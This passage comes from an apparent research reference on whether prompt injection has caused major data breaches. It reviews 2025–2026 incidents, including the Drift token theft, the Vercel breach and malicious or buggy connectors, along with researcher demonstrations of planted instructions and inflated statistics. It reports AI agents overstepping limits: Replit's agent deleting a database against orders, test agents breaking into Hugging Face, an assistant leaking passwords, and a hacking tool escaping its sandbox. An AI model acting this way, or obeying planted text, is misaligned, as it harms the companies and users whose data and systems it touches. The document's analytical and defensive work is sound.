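| 4 May 2026 | Grok's, at Bankr | 3 billion DRB (about $174,000) | About 80% | A user's message to Grok |
| 19 May 2026 | 14 wallets at Bankr | At least $170,000 | Bankr promised to repay it all | Unsettled; probably stolen keys |

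### No larger loss by December 2026

No company, court, regulator or incident-response firm appears to have named prompt injection as the cause of a larger loss between April and December 2026. The security press would be the most likely place to find such a case. The Hacker News' *Prompt Injection*, the outlet's running collection of articles on the subject, has twenty entries dated between 7 July and 23 September, and none reports a theft by this method.

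Most of the entries describe researchers' demonstrations. In one, hidden text on a web page could make Kiro, Amazon's newer coding tool, rewrite its own settings and run an attacker's code before Amazon patched the flaw. In another, instructions in an uploaded file made Rovo, an assistant from the software company Atlassian, collect a company's internal data and send it out. The security firm Varonis found three flaws in Microsoft's consumer Copilot that let one click pull data from connected apps, and saw no evidence that anyone had used them. Microsoft took about eight months to patch them.

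The same collection covers a practice that companies actually use on the public. Some websites have "Ask AI" buttons that open the visitor's own chatbot with a question already filled in. Most are harmless, but some tell the chatbot to remember the company as a trusted source, which could tilt its later recommendations. In February 2026, Microsoft identified 31 companies in 14 industries doing this. The visitor has to click the button, and the possible harm is biased advice. Nobody has measured how much these buttons change the answers people get.

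Other attacks of this kind appear to have failed. Researchers from Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL searched archived posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, for text meant to spread from one agent to the next. They found several attempts but none that succeeded. The payment scams that Zscaler found on web pages also have no confirmed victims.

Regulators and companies did report breaches involving AI agents in the autumn of 2026, but the accounts don't describe planted instructions:

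- In September Spain's data protection agency was investigating a breach in which an AI agent allegedly logged in to a system, found a weakness and reached personal data, according to Townsend (2026), in *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator*. The agent was the attacker's tool.
- On 15 October CERT-In, India's national cyber-security agency, warned that AI developers' own agents had gone beyond their tasks and opened Indian companies' business records. An official told The Indian Express, in *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents*, that the models came from OpenAI and Anthropic. The agents used passwords and settings that companies had left exposed.
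- In late October an AI hacking tool called ARTEX took customers' names, contact details and support conversations from the American software company WorkOS, as described in Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026). A security researcher came forward and said the tool had escaped from his test environment. An old internal application had been open to the internet and accepted an easily guessed credential.

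The WorkOS breach is the closest of the three to a large theft of customer data by an AI, but the researcher said he never meant to attack the company and had deleted the data without sharing it. WorkOS and an outside forensic firm checked his technical evidence and confirmed that his tool was responsible. Nobody has published how the tool got out, though a headline about the breach could easily make readers think of prompt injection.

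These cases also show that a search for public reports can miss attacks, because the victims may not notice them. WorkOS noticed the intrusion five days after it began, when an employee saw unusually heavy use of the system, and by then the download had finished. None of the Indian companies noticed anything until the AI developers told them. A company that misses an agent copying its records would probably also miss a planted instruction that made its own assistant copy them.

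## Breaches through AI integrations that needed no injection

In August 2025, thieves carried out what appears to be the largest theft of data through an AI integration, without having to trick a model. They stole the keys that a sales chatbot used to reach its customers' records, then downloaded the records. Other breaches involving AI products began with a bug in a connector, a malicious connector, an AI supplier's stolen credentials, or a test server that still had its default password.

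### The Salesloft Drift tokens

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Its owner, Salesloft, lets these companies link Drift to other services, including Salesforce. Drift's systems held an OAuth token for each link.

Salesloft hired Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, to investigate the theft. According to the findings in Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025, downloaded code from it, added a guest user and set up automated jobs. The intruder then got into Drift's servers in Amazon's cloud and took the tokens for customers' integrations. Tyler McLellan, a Google analyst, says in CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* that a single token stolen from Salesloft gave access to the tokens of every organisation linked to Drift.

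Nobody has said publicly how the intruder got into the GitHub account. The Hacker News (2025) reported in September that this was unknown, and the later summary of Mandiant's finished investigation doesn't explain it. The summary mentions personal access tokens, a kind of stored GitHub key, but not where the intruder got them. SecurityWeek reported Salesloft's statement that the campaign did not result from a weakness in Drift. That is true in that nobody has reported a flaw in the chatbot, but Drift's servers held the keys to hundreds of companies' accounts.

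Google's *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the thieves used the tokens to export records from many companies' Salesforce accounts between 8 and 18 August, including support cases, customer accounts, users and sales opportunities. They then searched the stolen text for passwords, Amazon cloud keys, and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the Drift tokens on 20 August. At first Salesloft believed that only customers who had linked Drift to Salesforce were affected, but on 28 August Google found that the thieves had also used Drift's email integration to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift as compromised.

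### Three minutes at Cloudflare

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, used Drift to let visitors to its website contact the company. Cloudflare (2025) published a log of the theft from its Salesforce account, with the thieves' actions timed to the second.

The attackers first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on the evening of 12 August. Over the next two days they listed the types of record in the account, counted customers and users, and looked up Salesforce's limit on requests. On 16 August they returned to count the support cases. The next morning they logged in from a different IP address and started a bulk export, which copied the text of the cases in just over three minutes. Less than half a minute later they deleted the export job to hide what they had done, but Cloudflare reconstructed their actions from other logs.

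The cases held customers' contact details and whatever customers had typed when asking for help, which sometimes included passwords or keys. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text and replaced them all, though it saw no suspicious use of them. McLellan told CyberScoop in late August that Mandiant had not seen anyone use the stolen credentials in its other investigations either, but that was only days after the thefts ended.

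Cloudflare learned of the theft on 23 August, six days after the export, when Salesforce and Salesloft told it.

### How many organisations lost data

Austin Larsen of Google told CyberScoop that his team knew of "over 700 potentially impacted organizations". Salesforce said a "small number of customers" were affected. Both can be true because Salesforce has so many customers. The Hacker News reported that 22 companies had confirmed by early September that they were affected, but companies that lost only routine sales records may never have announced it.

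The word "potentially" matters because the thieves could have stolen a company's token without taking its data. But they used a program to automate the theft for each organisation, and McLellan described the campaign as taking advantage of any organisation that used the integration. They very likely took data from more than 100 organisations, which is enough for part (d) of this reference's test for a major breach.

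The theft does not meet part (b), which requires prompt injection to be a necessary link in the attack. Drift might have been a promising target for injection, since any visitor could type to it and its token gave access to customer records, but nobody has reported that the thieves typed anything to it. How the thieves got into GitHub is still unexplained. An injected coding agent could in theory have let them in, but no investigator has suggested this, and there are plenty of more ordinary ways to lose a GitHub key.

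### Vercel and an employee's AI office suite

Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications, disclosed a breach on 19 April 2026 that also began with a stolen token. Both companies involved have published accounts that agree on the main facts.

Context.ai, a small company, had offered an "AI Office Suite" in which agents could act in a user's other applications. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. In March 2026 an intruder got into Context.ai's servers and probably took some users' OAuth tokens. According to Vercel (2026), the intruder then used a token to take over the employee's Google account and, through it, the employee's Vercel account. From there the intruder reached Vercel's internal systems and read customers' environment variables, settings that a program loads when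 it runs and that often include passwords and keys. Vercel encrypts these variables, but it could decrypt those not marked "sensitive", and the intruder did so.

Vercel traces the breach to the compromise at Context.ai, while Context.ai notes that Vercel's settings allowed an employee to grant such broad access to a company account. Both points are correct. Context.ai had found the intrusion in March, hired a forensic firm and shut down the affected servers, but shutting down a server doesn't revoke tokens already copied from it. Context.ai learned of the stolen tokens only in April, from information that Vercel supplied.

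Arcade's *Vercel, Context.ai and the OAuth hoarding problem* says the failure was "not prompt injection". It attributes the breach to an old pattern in which an outside application stores long-lived tokens with broad permissions, making it an attractive target. Arcade works in agent security and has an interest in the subject, but Vercel's and Context.ai's own accounts support this explanation.

The scale is less clear than in the Drift case. Vercel identified a "limited subset" of customers whose variables the intruder had read, and later a few more. It also warned that the compromise of Context.ai could affect hundreds of users in many organisations, but neither company has published how many organisations lost data. Someone offered what they said was Vercel's data for sale on a criminal forum, but Trend Micro lists that claim as unverified. Vercel closed the incident in October 2026. The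 breach does not meet part (b), and nobody has shown that it meets part (d).

### Asana's faulty connector

A connector can expose data without any theft. Asana, which makes project management software, launched an MCP server on 1 May 2025 so that customers could query their projects from AI applications. On 4 June it found a bug that could have let one customer's users see another customer's information. Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) reports that the exposed data could include tasks, comments, team details and uploaded files, and that Asana estimated about 1,000 customers were affected.

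Asana took the server offline until 17 June. Its incident report doesn't explain the coding error, as Jessica Lyons of The Register pointed out, but UpGuard (2025) says no external attack caused it. Asana told customers that the bug "could have potentially exposed certain information", so the figure of 1,000 refers to customers whose data others might have seen. Some users may have noticed unfamiliar projects in their AI assistant's answers, but nobody seems to have reported doing anything with them.

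A bug like this could occur in any web service with many customers. Asana's estimate would easily pass the 100-organisation threshold if an attacker had taken the data, but there was no attacker, so the case fails both parts (a) and (b).

### A connector that copied the mail

In September 2025, the security firm Koi Security reported a malicious connector, an npm package called postmark-mcp. It let AI agents send email through Postmark, a service that companies use to send email from their applications. The package's author had no connection to Postmark. The early versions only sent email, but the author then released a version with one added line that blind-copied every email to his own address.

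Users had no easy way to notice the extra copy. The agent wrote the email they had asked for and sent it to the right person, and the connector made the copy in the background.

Koi estimated that the package had reached about 300 organisations, but this is a guess that assumes a fifth of the roughly 1,500 weekly downloads came from organisations that used it. As in the Cline case, downloads are a poor guide to the number of victims. If Koi was right, postmark-mcp could meet part (d), although nobody has published a list of victims or any of the copied mail. It clearly fails part (b), because the author wrote the software that ran the model's tool calls and never had to influence the model.

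### Connectors that change after approval

The developer of postmark-mcp betrayed his users through an update to a package they had already installed. Honest companies also update their connectors often. PromptArmor, which sells connector monitoring, tracked 2,517 connectors for Claude and ChatGPT from mid-May to the end of June 2026 and reported in *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* that 931 of them (37%) changed in some way.

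Most of the changes had nothing to do with permissions:

| Change | Number |
|---|---|
| New tools in existing connectors | 1,686 |
| Rewritten tool descriptions | 1,127 |
| Tools that changed the inputs they accept | 664 |
| Connectors that began adding their own instructions to the model's context | 283 |
| New permission scopes requested | 86 |
| Read-only connectors that gained tools for creating, editing or deleting | 21 |

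Slack's connector went from 1 scope to 34, Brex's added 16, and Dropbox's went from none to 8, which together would account for about two-thirds of the new scopes. Dropbox's connector also grew from 8 tools to 24, four of which ChatGPT flags as destructive. The claim that a connector changes every nine minutes implies about 6,700 changes in six weeks, but the changes PromptArmor itemises add up to roughly 3,900, so PromptArmor must be counting other kinds as well.

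PromptArmor writes that these changes rarely come with a notification or a request for new consent. Normally a service can't add permissions to an existing OAuth token without asking the user again. But if a connector's token already allows more than its tools do, as with OpenAI's Gmail connector, the user may not see a permission screen when the company adds a tool.

The 283 connectors that write instructions into the model's context are closest to this reference's subject. ChatGPT had only recently added a field for such instructions, and connector makers began using it within weeks. Most use it to help the model work with their tools. A connector from the company Aleph instructs the agent to send feedback whenever a tool gives a poor result, and PromptArmor warns that the feedback could contain the user's private data. Text from a third party steers the agent here, though the user chose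 to install the connector.

PromptArmor reports no harm from any of the changes. Its study shows that a connector a company checked in May may have been rather different by July, which would make a breach like postmark-mcp hard to prevent with a single check.

### Notion, Fireworks and other AI suppliers

Customers of AI products often don't know which companies handle their data. PromptArmor's *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI* found that 189 of the 487 connectors in Claude's directory appeared to pass requests to a second AI service.

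In November 2026 a breach at one such supplier, Fireworks AI, affected customers of Notion, a program for notes and shared documents. Notion used Fireworks, which runs AI models for other companies, to generate some of its assistant's answers and to sort users' questions for Insights, a feature that shows companies how their staff use AI. UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* (2026) gives the sequence of events. On 2 November Fireworks told its partners of an intrusion, which the developers at first believed involved only artificial test data. Notion cut the connection the next morning and deleted its files from Fireworks. On 6 November Fireworks warned that real customer records might be involved, and two days later the companies knew which ones.

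The intruder had taken transcripts of conversations with Notion's assistant from less than 1% of workspaces. Most transcripts carried no author's name or workspace number, which limits the damage. But they included whatever people had typed, and people paste passwords and keys into chatbots, much as Cloudflare's customers pasted them into support requests. Fireworks attributed the intrusion to unauthorised use of its internal credentials, which also exposed the environment variables of some client accounts. UA.News does not report how the intruder got the credentials.

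Notion is popular enough that less than 1% of its workspaces could still be more than 100 organisations, so the breach might meet part (d). The breach fails part (b) because nothing in the published account involves planted text.

In the same week, *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) grouped three more companies' disclosures and gave two links to AI. Hackers had been stealing access tokens for AI services to run models at somebody else's expense, and had been using AI-assisted tools to speed up their attacks. Neither requires anyone to plant instructions for a victim's agent. The intruder at WorkOS was the researcher's hacking tool described in the previous section.

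### Agents that did damage on their own

Some of the best-known incidents had no human attacker. In July 2025 a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, an investor who was trying it out, although he had told it to make no changes. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, without any person ordering the attack. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in, apparently mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked. Udinmwen's *'I leaked secrets'* (2026) describes a smaller case, in which a coding assistant couldn't find a configuration file during a routine code review, read all of the computer's environment variables instead, and leaked live passwords. All three cases fail part (a), and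 an agent that resisted every injection could still have caused any of them.

### Attackers who used AI as a tool

Chainstack, which runs infrastructure for blockchain companies, lost customers' names, email addresses and password hashes (scrambled versions of passwords) in late October 2026. The Block called the breach "AI-powered" because, according to Chainstack, the attacker used ARTEX, the same AI hacking tool used to take WorkOS's data, though The Block doesn't connect the two breaches. The attacker got in through Grafana, a program for monitoring servers, which someone at Chainstack had set up in a test environment open to the internet with the default administrator password still in place. The attacker reached the test environment on 26 October and parts of the live systems three days later, and Chainstack cut off the access on 31 October. The AI may well have made the attack faster,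 but a patient person could have got in the same way without it. The breach fails part (b) because the only reported AI agent belonged to the attacker and did what he wanted.

### Why headlines group these cases together

CyberScoop's headline linked the Drift thefts to a "third-party AI agent", and Neowin's was *Cloudflare joins growing list of companies hit by Salesloft AI breach*. Both are accurate, since Drift is an AI agent and the thieves used its tokens, but a reader could easily conclude that someone had tricked the chatbot.

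One reason for the label is that reporters usually learn which product was involved before they learn the cause. CyberScoop's article appeared in the week Google announced the thefts, and Salesloft disclosed the GitHub intrusion only in September. AI also appears in each of these stories, as the product whose keys were stolen, the supplier, the connector's purpose, the thing that went wrong or the attacker's tool, and a headline is too short to say which. CyberScoop did explain in the article that the thieves had used stolen tokens.

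| Case | What let the data out or did the damage | Known scale | Parts of the test it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift, August 2025 | Stolen OAuth tokens | Over 700 organisations potentially affected | (b) |
| Vercel, April 2026 | A stolen OAuth token | A "limited subset" of customers | (b); (d) not shown |
| Asana, June 2025 | A bug in the MCP server | About 1,000 customers exposed | (a), (b); no known misuse |
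| postmark-mcp, September 2025 | The connector's own code | About 300 organisations, by a rough guess | (b); (d) not shown |
| Notion and Fireworks, November 2026 | Misused internal credentials | Under 1% of workspaces | (b); (d) not shown |
| Replit, July 2025 | The agent's own error | One customer's database | (a), (b), (d) |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Agents in a test | One company | (a), (b); (d) not shown |
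| Chainstack, October 2026 | A default password | One company's customers, number unpublished | (b); (d) not shown |

Every case in the table fails part (b) of the test. Without part (b), the question would be only whether attackers have caused a major breach through an AI integration, and the answer would be yes because of Drift.

### The attackers' cheapest route

The Drift thieves avoided nearly every step at which a planted email can fail. Cloudflare reported that they queried the database directly, first for the number of cases and then for all the cases. If a query didn't return what they wanted, they could write another without going through a model that might refuse.

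A thief who breaks into a supplier's store of tokens can also reach many victims with one intrusion, whereas a prompt injection has to reach each company separately. Even attackers who could give orders to their victims' AI tools have preferred simpler methods. The thieves behind the Nx packages gave such orders, but they took the most important GitHub tokens with a standard command.

This suggests that stealing keys is currently the easier way to rob many companies at once, at least for someone who can break into a supplier. The Drift theft still took time, since the intruder was in Salesloft's GitHub account months before the first export. Nobody knows how many similar attempts against other suppliers failed. A thief who can't break into a supplier might find it easier to send emails to a few hundred AI assistants.

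The comparison is also biased towards thefts that leave clear traces. Salesloft could tell its customers to look for Drift connections from unfamiliar internet addresses, because genuine Drift traffic came only from a known list of addresses. A chatbot hijacked by prompt injection would have sent its requests from an address on that list, so this check would have missed them.

The balance could shift toward prompt injection as companies protect their tokens better. After the theft, Cloudflare recommended that companies restrict each integration to approved IP addresses, give it as little access as possible and replace its keys often. The address restriction would probably have stopped the Drift thieves from using the tokens on their own machines. It wouldn't stop a planted instruction, because the agent following the instruction already has an approved address and a valid key.

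## How incidents are reported, classified and counted

If an attacker stole from a company by planting an instruction for its AI agent, the public would learn the cause only if someone chose to publish it. The main breach-reporting laws don't require companies to disclose that an agent followed an outsider's text. Researchers publish their tests much more readily and explain every step. Many of the commonly quoted lists and percentages about prompt injection are therefore based largely on tests, and some present tests as attacks.

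### From a finding to a CVE

A researcher who finds a flaw usually reports it to the vendor first, often through a bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders for valid reports. The vendor decides whether the behaviour is a flaw, how much to pay for the report and whether to publish an advisory. If the researcher writes a blog post, it is generally the fullest account of how the attack works, but the researcher can't see whether anyone else has used the attack.

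Vendors sometimes pay a researcher for reporting a flaw but publish nothing about it. According to Daily AI Bites' *The Hidden Security Crisis in AI Agents* (2026), the researcher Aonan Guan got coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub to leak keys by hiding instructions in pull requests and issues. All three companies paid him ($100 from Anthropic and $500 from GitHub), but none published an advisory or issued a CVE. Daily AI Bites is an unsigned site that is careless with statistics, so its details need some caution. The story is still plausible, because Invariant Labs' attack on the GitHub MCP server has no CVE either.

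A CVE record names the affected product, describes the flaw and usually gives a severity score. Large vendors assign CVE numbers for their own products, so the company that made the mistake often decides whether the flaw gets a number.

A customer's mistake in setting up an agent doesn't normally get a CVE, because the vendor has nothing to fix. With agents, it is often unclear whether the mistake was the customer's or the vendor's. The attack on ServiceNow's agents relied on default settings, but ServiceNow called the behaviour intended and had nothing to patch. Microsoft patched the attack on Copilot Studio and gave it a CVE. A count of CVEs would therefore include the Copilot Studio attack and miss the ServiceNow one, although in both cases an agent followed planted text and gave away records.

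A CVE also doesn't show that anyone has attacked the product. *Prompt injection explained*, a guide by the security vendor Vectra AI, cites the CVEs for EchoLeak and for flaws in two coding tools as proof that attackers are "actively targeting" AI systems in use, but EchoLeak has no known victims. The US cyber-security agency CISA keeps a separate catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have used, and an entry there would be much better evidence of an attack.

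### What breach laws ask for

Suppose Dana's wholesaler is in the EU, and the message that her assistant forwarded contained customers' bank details. Article 33 of the General Data Protection Regulation requires the firm to tell the data protection authority what kind of breach it was, roughly how many people and records it affected, what the consequences may be and what the firm is doing about it. It doesn't require the firm to report the technical cause, so the firm could truthfully write that an unauthorised person had obtained customer data from an employee's mailbox.

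The authority can ask for more information, but it doesn't normally publish these notices. Customers must be told about the breach only if it puts them at high risk, and that notice must be in plain language, so it is unlikely to explain technical details such as context windows.

Under a rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023, a company listed in the United States must describe the nature, scope and timing of any cyber incident that matters to investors, and the likely effect on its business. It may leave out technical details that would hamper its response. A company could satisfy the rule by reporting that a third party gained access to data in a cloud application, without disclosing whether the third party stole a token or emailed an instruction to an agent.

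These duties make a very large theft hard to hide, but they let the company leave out how it happened. Cloudflare and Vercel published far more than a short notice would have contained, which is largely why we know what caused their breaches. A theft through prompt injection that passed the size threshold in part (d) of the test for a major breach could already be public under a vaguer description. Nobody can say how likely that is, but it is more plausible than a theft of that size staying entirely secret.

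### The OECD's machine-written entries

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers press reports about AI and sorts them into incidents, where an AI system led to harm, and hazards, where it could have done. A language model writes the summaries and the reasons for each classification. The OECD marks this text as AI-generated and warns readers not to treat it as the organisation's official view.

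The OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* covers Capsule Security's findings in Copilot Studio and Agentforce. According to its machine-written explanation, the findings count as an incident because the flaws "were exploited in practice (not just theoretical)" and data leaked despite patches.

There is no public evidence that anyone but Capsule exploited either flaw. The entry lists no attacker or victim, and Microsoft marked the Copilot Studio flaw "Not Exploited". The evidence is weaker for Agentforce, since Salesforce's quoted reply didn't address whether the flaw had been exploited. The findings should have been classified as a hazard, but the model seems to have treated a successful test as a theft. Its explanation also cites the detailed description of the attack and the patching timeline as support, but any good research report contains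 both.

The monitor made a similar mistake with ZombieAgent, reporting that thefts "had already occurred". It does better with events that the press clearly described as crimes. OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026) reports that hackers used Claude and sometimes ChatGPT to attack Mexican government agencies and took 150 gigabytes of taxpayer and voter data between December 2025 and January 2026. This was a real theft, and probably a major one, but it fails part (b) of the test because the hackers had bypassed the chatbots' safeguards and were using them as tools. In a count of the OECD's incidents, the Mexican theft and Capsule's test would each count as one.

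### Lists that people edit

The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, relies on human editors. Its *Incident 1680* covers the Cline compromise. The entry's editor, Daniel Atherton, uses cautious wording, as the evidence warrants, writing that an unknown actor "reportedly" exploited prompt injection and a poisoned cache to get the publishing credentials, and that Cline found no evidence of exposed user data.

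The entry has other weaknesses. It is dated 17 February, when the altered package appeared, so a search for January would miss the attack even though someone planted the instruction on 28 January. It lists the npm registry among the implicated AI systems, but the registry isn't an AI system. It links to five reports, two of them Cline's own responses, but omits Michael Bargury's, which identified the planted issue and gives the best evidence that an injection took place.

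The database's rules also affect any count based on it. It only includes incidents with a report published elsewhere, so it leaves out breaches that nobody writes about. If a new event has the same causes, harms and AI system as an old one, the editors may attach it to the old entry as a "variant". Ten companies robbed through the same email could therefore count as one incident or as ten.

OWASP, the open security community that publishes a list of the top risks for language-model applications, also publishes round-ups of incidents. OWASP (2025) says its spring 2025 round-up mixes documented exploits with vulnerability research. OWASP describes its early 2026 round-up as a list of major incidents that isn't meant to be exhaustive. According to SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains*, one of the most significant cases in the 2026 round-up is the Mexican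 theft, which is again a case where the attackers used AI as their own tool.

The next round-up, for April to June 2026, has six "selected" cases, which include both incidents and technical disclosures. Its period overlaps with that of the earlier list, which runs to 11 April. These round-ups are useful to people who defend systems, but the number of entries reflects what the editors chose. By contrast, *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public index, has more than 7,000 entries, with severity grades that go down to "info". The index also covers several years, but the difference in size comes almost entirely from the rules for inclusion. Neither count estimates how often attackers succeed.

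### How tests turn into attacks

The phrase "real-world" causes some of the confusion. The academic paper *EchoLeak* describes its attack in the title as the first real-world exploit of its kind in a production system. Companies were using the product, but the researchers attacked only their own account.

The Center for Internet Security (CIS), an American nonprofit that advises state and local governments, published its white paper *Prompt Injections* (2026) on 18 March. The paper's summary cites open-source reporting that criminals "are already testing" such attacks. In a press release on 1 April, CIS (2026) made a stronger claim, promising "real-world examples where attackers used prompt injections" to steal credentials and internal documents.

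Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* describes four of the report's examples and calls several of them proofs of concept. In the first, a coding assistant read instructions hidden in a documentation page and sent out code and a cloud key. The second is Morris II, an experimental worm that spread between AI email assistants. The third is GeminiJack, a flaw researchers found in Google's enterprise search. The fourth is the wiping prompt in Amazon Q, which is the only one of the four that involved a hostile outsider, but a syntax error kept it from running.

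Percentages change meaning in a similar way. HackerOne runs bug-bounty programmes for other companies, and Witts (2025), in *HackerOne*, reports that valid findings of prompt injection on its platform rose by 540% in a year. The data came from about 1,820 researchers, 99 customers and 580,000 vulnerabilities of all kinds. A rise in findings may mean that more products have the flaw, more researchers are looking for it, or more companies will pay for reports of it, but it doesn't measure crime. Witts nevertheless introduces the figure by writing that "attacks targeting production AI are surging". SonnyLabs' *The 2025 Prompt Injection Threat Landscape* (2025) put "540% Surge in Attacks" in the title, although its own list of statistics correctly refers to reports.

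According to ITPro's *CrowdStrike says AI is officially supercharging cyber attacks*, the large security company CrowdStrike found in its 2026 threat report that criminals had put malicious prompts into legitimate AI tools at more than 90 organisations to generate commands for stealing passwords and cryptocurrency. ThreatCluster's *Prompt Injection Attacks Surge, Targeting AI Systems in 2025* (2026), a summary of press reports, counts these as 90 organisations that "fell victim to prompt injection attacks".

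Ninety organisations is close to the 100 that part (d) requires, so the wording matters. CrowdStrike's description closely resembles the Nx attack, in which malware already on a developer's machine prompted the developer's own AI tools. ITPro doesn't say which incidents CrowdStrike meant. If they were like the Nx attack, the attackers were running code on the machines before any AI tool received a prompt, and the injection was probably not a necessary link. ThreatCluster also includes the Morse-code theft from Grok's wallet in its account of 2025, although it happened in May 2026.

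### The 340% rise

Many articles state that prompt injection attacks rose by 340% in a year, and several credit the figure to CIS. Logan Kelly of Waxell, which sells controls for AI agents, calls it the headline finding of the CIS report. He says the report drew it from other companies' data for the last quarter of 2025, but he doesn't name the companies. A Daily AI Bites article of 16 April also presents the figure as a CIS finding.

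The number doesn't appear in CIS's summary of the white paper, its press release, or Help Net Security's account of the report. An organisation that had measured a fourfold increase would be unlikely to leave it out of its own press release. Other sources also give the figure different origins. ThreatCluster's *OrcaRouter AI Threat Report 2026 Highlights Rising Prompt Injection Risks* credits it to a report by OrcaRouter, and AstraBastion's *State of AI Security 2026* presents it as a result of the security vendor's own analysis of more than 10,000 incidents.

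| Where the figure appears | What rose by 340% | Who supposedly measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Kelly | Documented attempts | CIS, from other companies' data |
| Daily AI Bites | Attacks | CIS |
| ThreatCluster | Attacks | OrcaRouter |
| AstraBastion | Attacks | AstraBastion |

The figure has also circulated as a rise in money lost. It is much more likely that the number was copied from page to page and attributed to a new source along the way than that three organisations measured the same increase independently. None of these accounts gives the number of attacks in either year. The figure can't be traced to CIS or to any published count, so it isn't usable as evidence.

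Kelly's article shows how a statistic can be credited to the wrong source. He correctly credits VentureBeat with a survey of 100 technical decision-makers in which 34.7% said their organisations had dedicated defences against prompt injection. Later, he credits CIS with documenting that roughly two-thirds of deployments lack them. He also attributes to CIS the claim that 67% of successful attacks went unnoticed for more than 72 hours. AstraBastion's findings also include a 67% figure, but it is the share of companies whose staff use AI tools without approval.

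Unsourced stories about victims also circulate. Kelly describes an assistant that forwarded a company's entire client database after reading a hidden instruction in an invoice. Daily AI Bites, citing the security firm Zenity, reports that purchasing agents approved $5 million in fraudulent orders. The first story, if true, could be a major breach. But neither account names the company, and no document supports either, so both fail part (e).

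### Investigations, surveys and product data

Mandiant's annual breach report draws on the firm's own investigations, and Verizon's draws on incident records that many organisations contribute. These studies can attribute a breach to prompt injection only when an investigator found the planted text or some other trace of it. Their counts are therefore likely to be too low, but each case they include has at least been investigated.

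Surveys record what employees believe happened. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach* study for 2025 covered 600 organisations, and 13% of them reported a breach of an AI model or application. This category is much broader than prompt injection. A company could reasonably have answered yes if it had lost records through a stolen Drift token or been affected by a bug in a connector.

The 13% is also a share of breached organisations only, because IBM studied only organisations that had suffered a data breach. ThreatCluster's summary of the OrcaRouter report includes the claim that "13% of organizations have been breached through AI models", mainly because of poor access controls. This is very probably IBM's result with the restriction to breached organisations left out, since IBM found that 97% of the affected organisations lacked proper access controls for AI. A reader would conclude that about one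 in eight of all organisations had suffered such a breach, which IBM's study can't show.

The third kind is data from a security company's own products. Check Point's *AI Security, 2026* (2026), which combines such data with research and case studies, reports that "high-risk" prompts to AI tools doubled in a year. Check Point presents this figure as part of the exposure that companies create by adopting AI. That exposure can grow without an attacker, as when an employee pastes a customer list into a chatbot. Product data can reveal a trend early, but its totals can also grow when the company gains customers or changes what it treats as risky.

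### Who gains from a loud or a quiet account

Security vendors benefit when readers are alarmed. Kelly's article cites the 340% figure, then explains how Waxell's product would have blocked the attacks, and AstraBastion offers its full report as a download next to the alarming numbers. Neither risked much by being wrong, because few readers look for the original source. A vendor that names a product and publishes the steps of an attack risks more, because the product's maker can contradict it. This is a good reason to trust Aim Labs on EchoLeak more than any vendor's percentage.

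Companies that lose data usually gain from saying little, because details invite lawsuits and embarrassment. But some gain from blaming AI. Chainstack told the press that an attacker had used an AI hacking tool, which sounds more impressive than getting in through a default password on a server open to the internet. Bankr's explanation of the theft from Grok's wallet drew attention to Grok's mistake and away from Bankr's own. When a company says injection caused its loss, the claim may be true but omit the less flattering part of the explanation.

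AI developers have mixed motives for disclosing security problems. They can fix a flaw on their own servers without telling anyone, as OpenAI did at first with ShadowLeak, and each published case makes customers more nervous about connecting their mailboxes. Admitting that the general problem is unsolved, as OpenAI has done, is less damaging to them and shifts some of the responsibility to the customers who decide what an agent can access. But such an admission doesn't help anyone find out whether a particular customer lost data.

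When vendors exaggerate, they mostly inflate the number of attacks, which doesn't make up for victims' silence about what caused actual thefts. The robbed company and the developer of its assistant are best placed to recognise a theft by prompt injection, but they have the least to gain from announcing it.

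## Why a breach is hard to trace to an injected instruction

A company may be unable to find out how it lost its data, even if it is willing to publish the cause. Suppose Dana's assistant emails the wholesaler's customer list to an address nobody at the firm recognises. The firm learns of this 90 days later, when customers complain about fake invoices, and hires an investigator. She has to consider whether an outsider planted an instruction, a thief used a stolen token, an employee sent the list on purpose, or the assistant made a mistake.

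### What the investigator would have to prove

To prove injection, she needs four things:

1. the exact text in the model's context when it sent the list
2. evidence that the instruction in that text came from an outsider
3. a record of the tool calls that followed
4. grounds for thinking the assistant would not have sent the list without the instruction

The second matters because an employee who wanted the list could email herself a planted instruction as cover. The fourth is the hardest to show because no log records what would otherwise have happened, but the argument for it can still be strong. If a stranger's email gave an address for the customer list, and the list went there a minute after the assistant read the email, hardly anyone would call it a coincidence.

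The investigator will therefore want to know where the address appeared before the assistant used it. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026), a study of saved agent runs from an earlier series of prompt-injection tests, discusses the same problem for an automated payment. A tool log can show what the agent submitted and what came back, but the agent's explanation shows only what the agent wrote. If the agent cites its source as "in-3", the investigator needs a record of which input had that label, since even a correct guess isn't evidence.

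### Permitted actions in the access log

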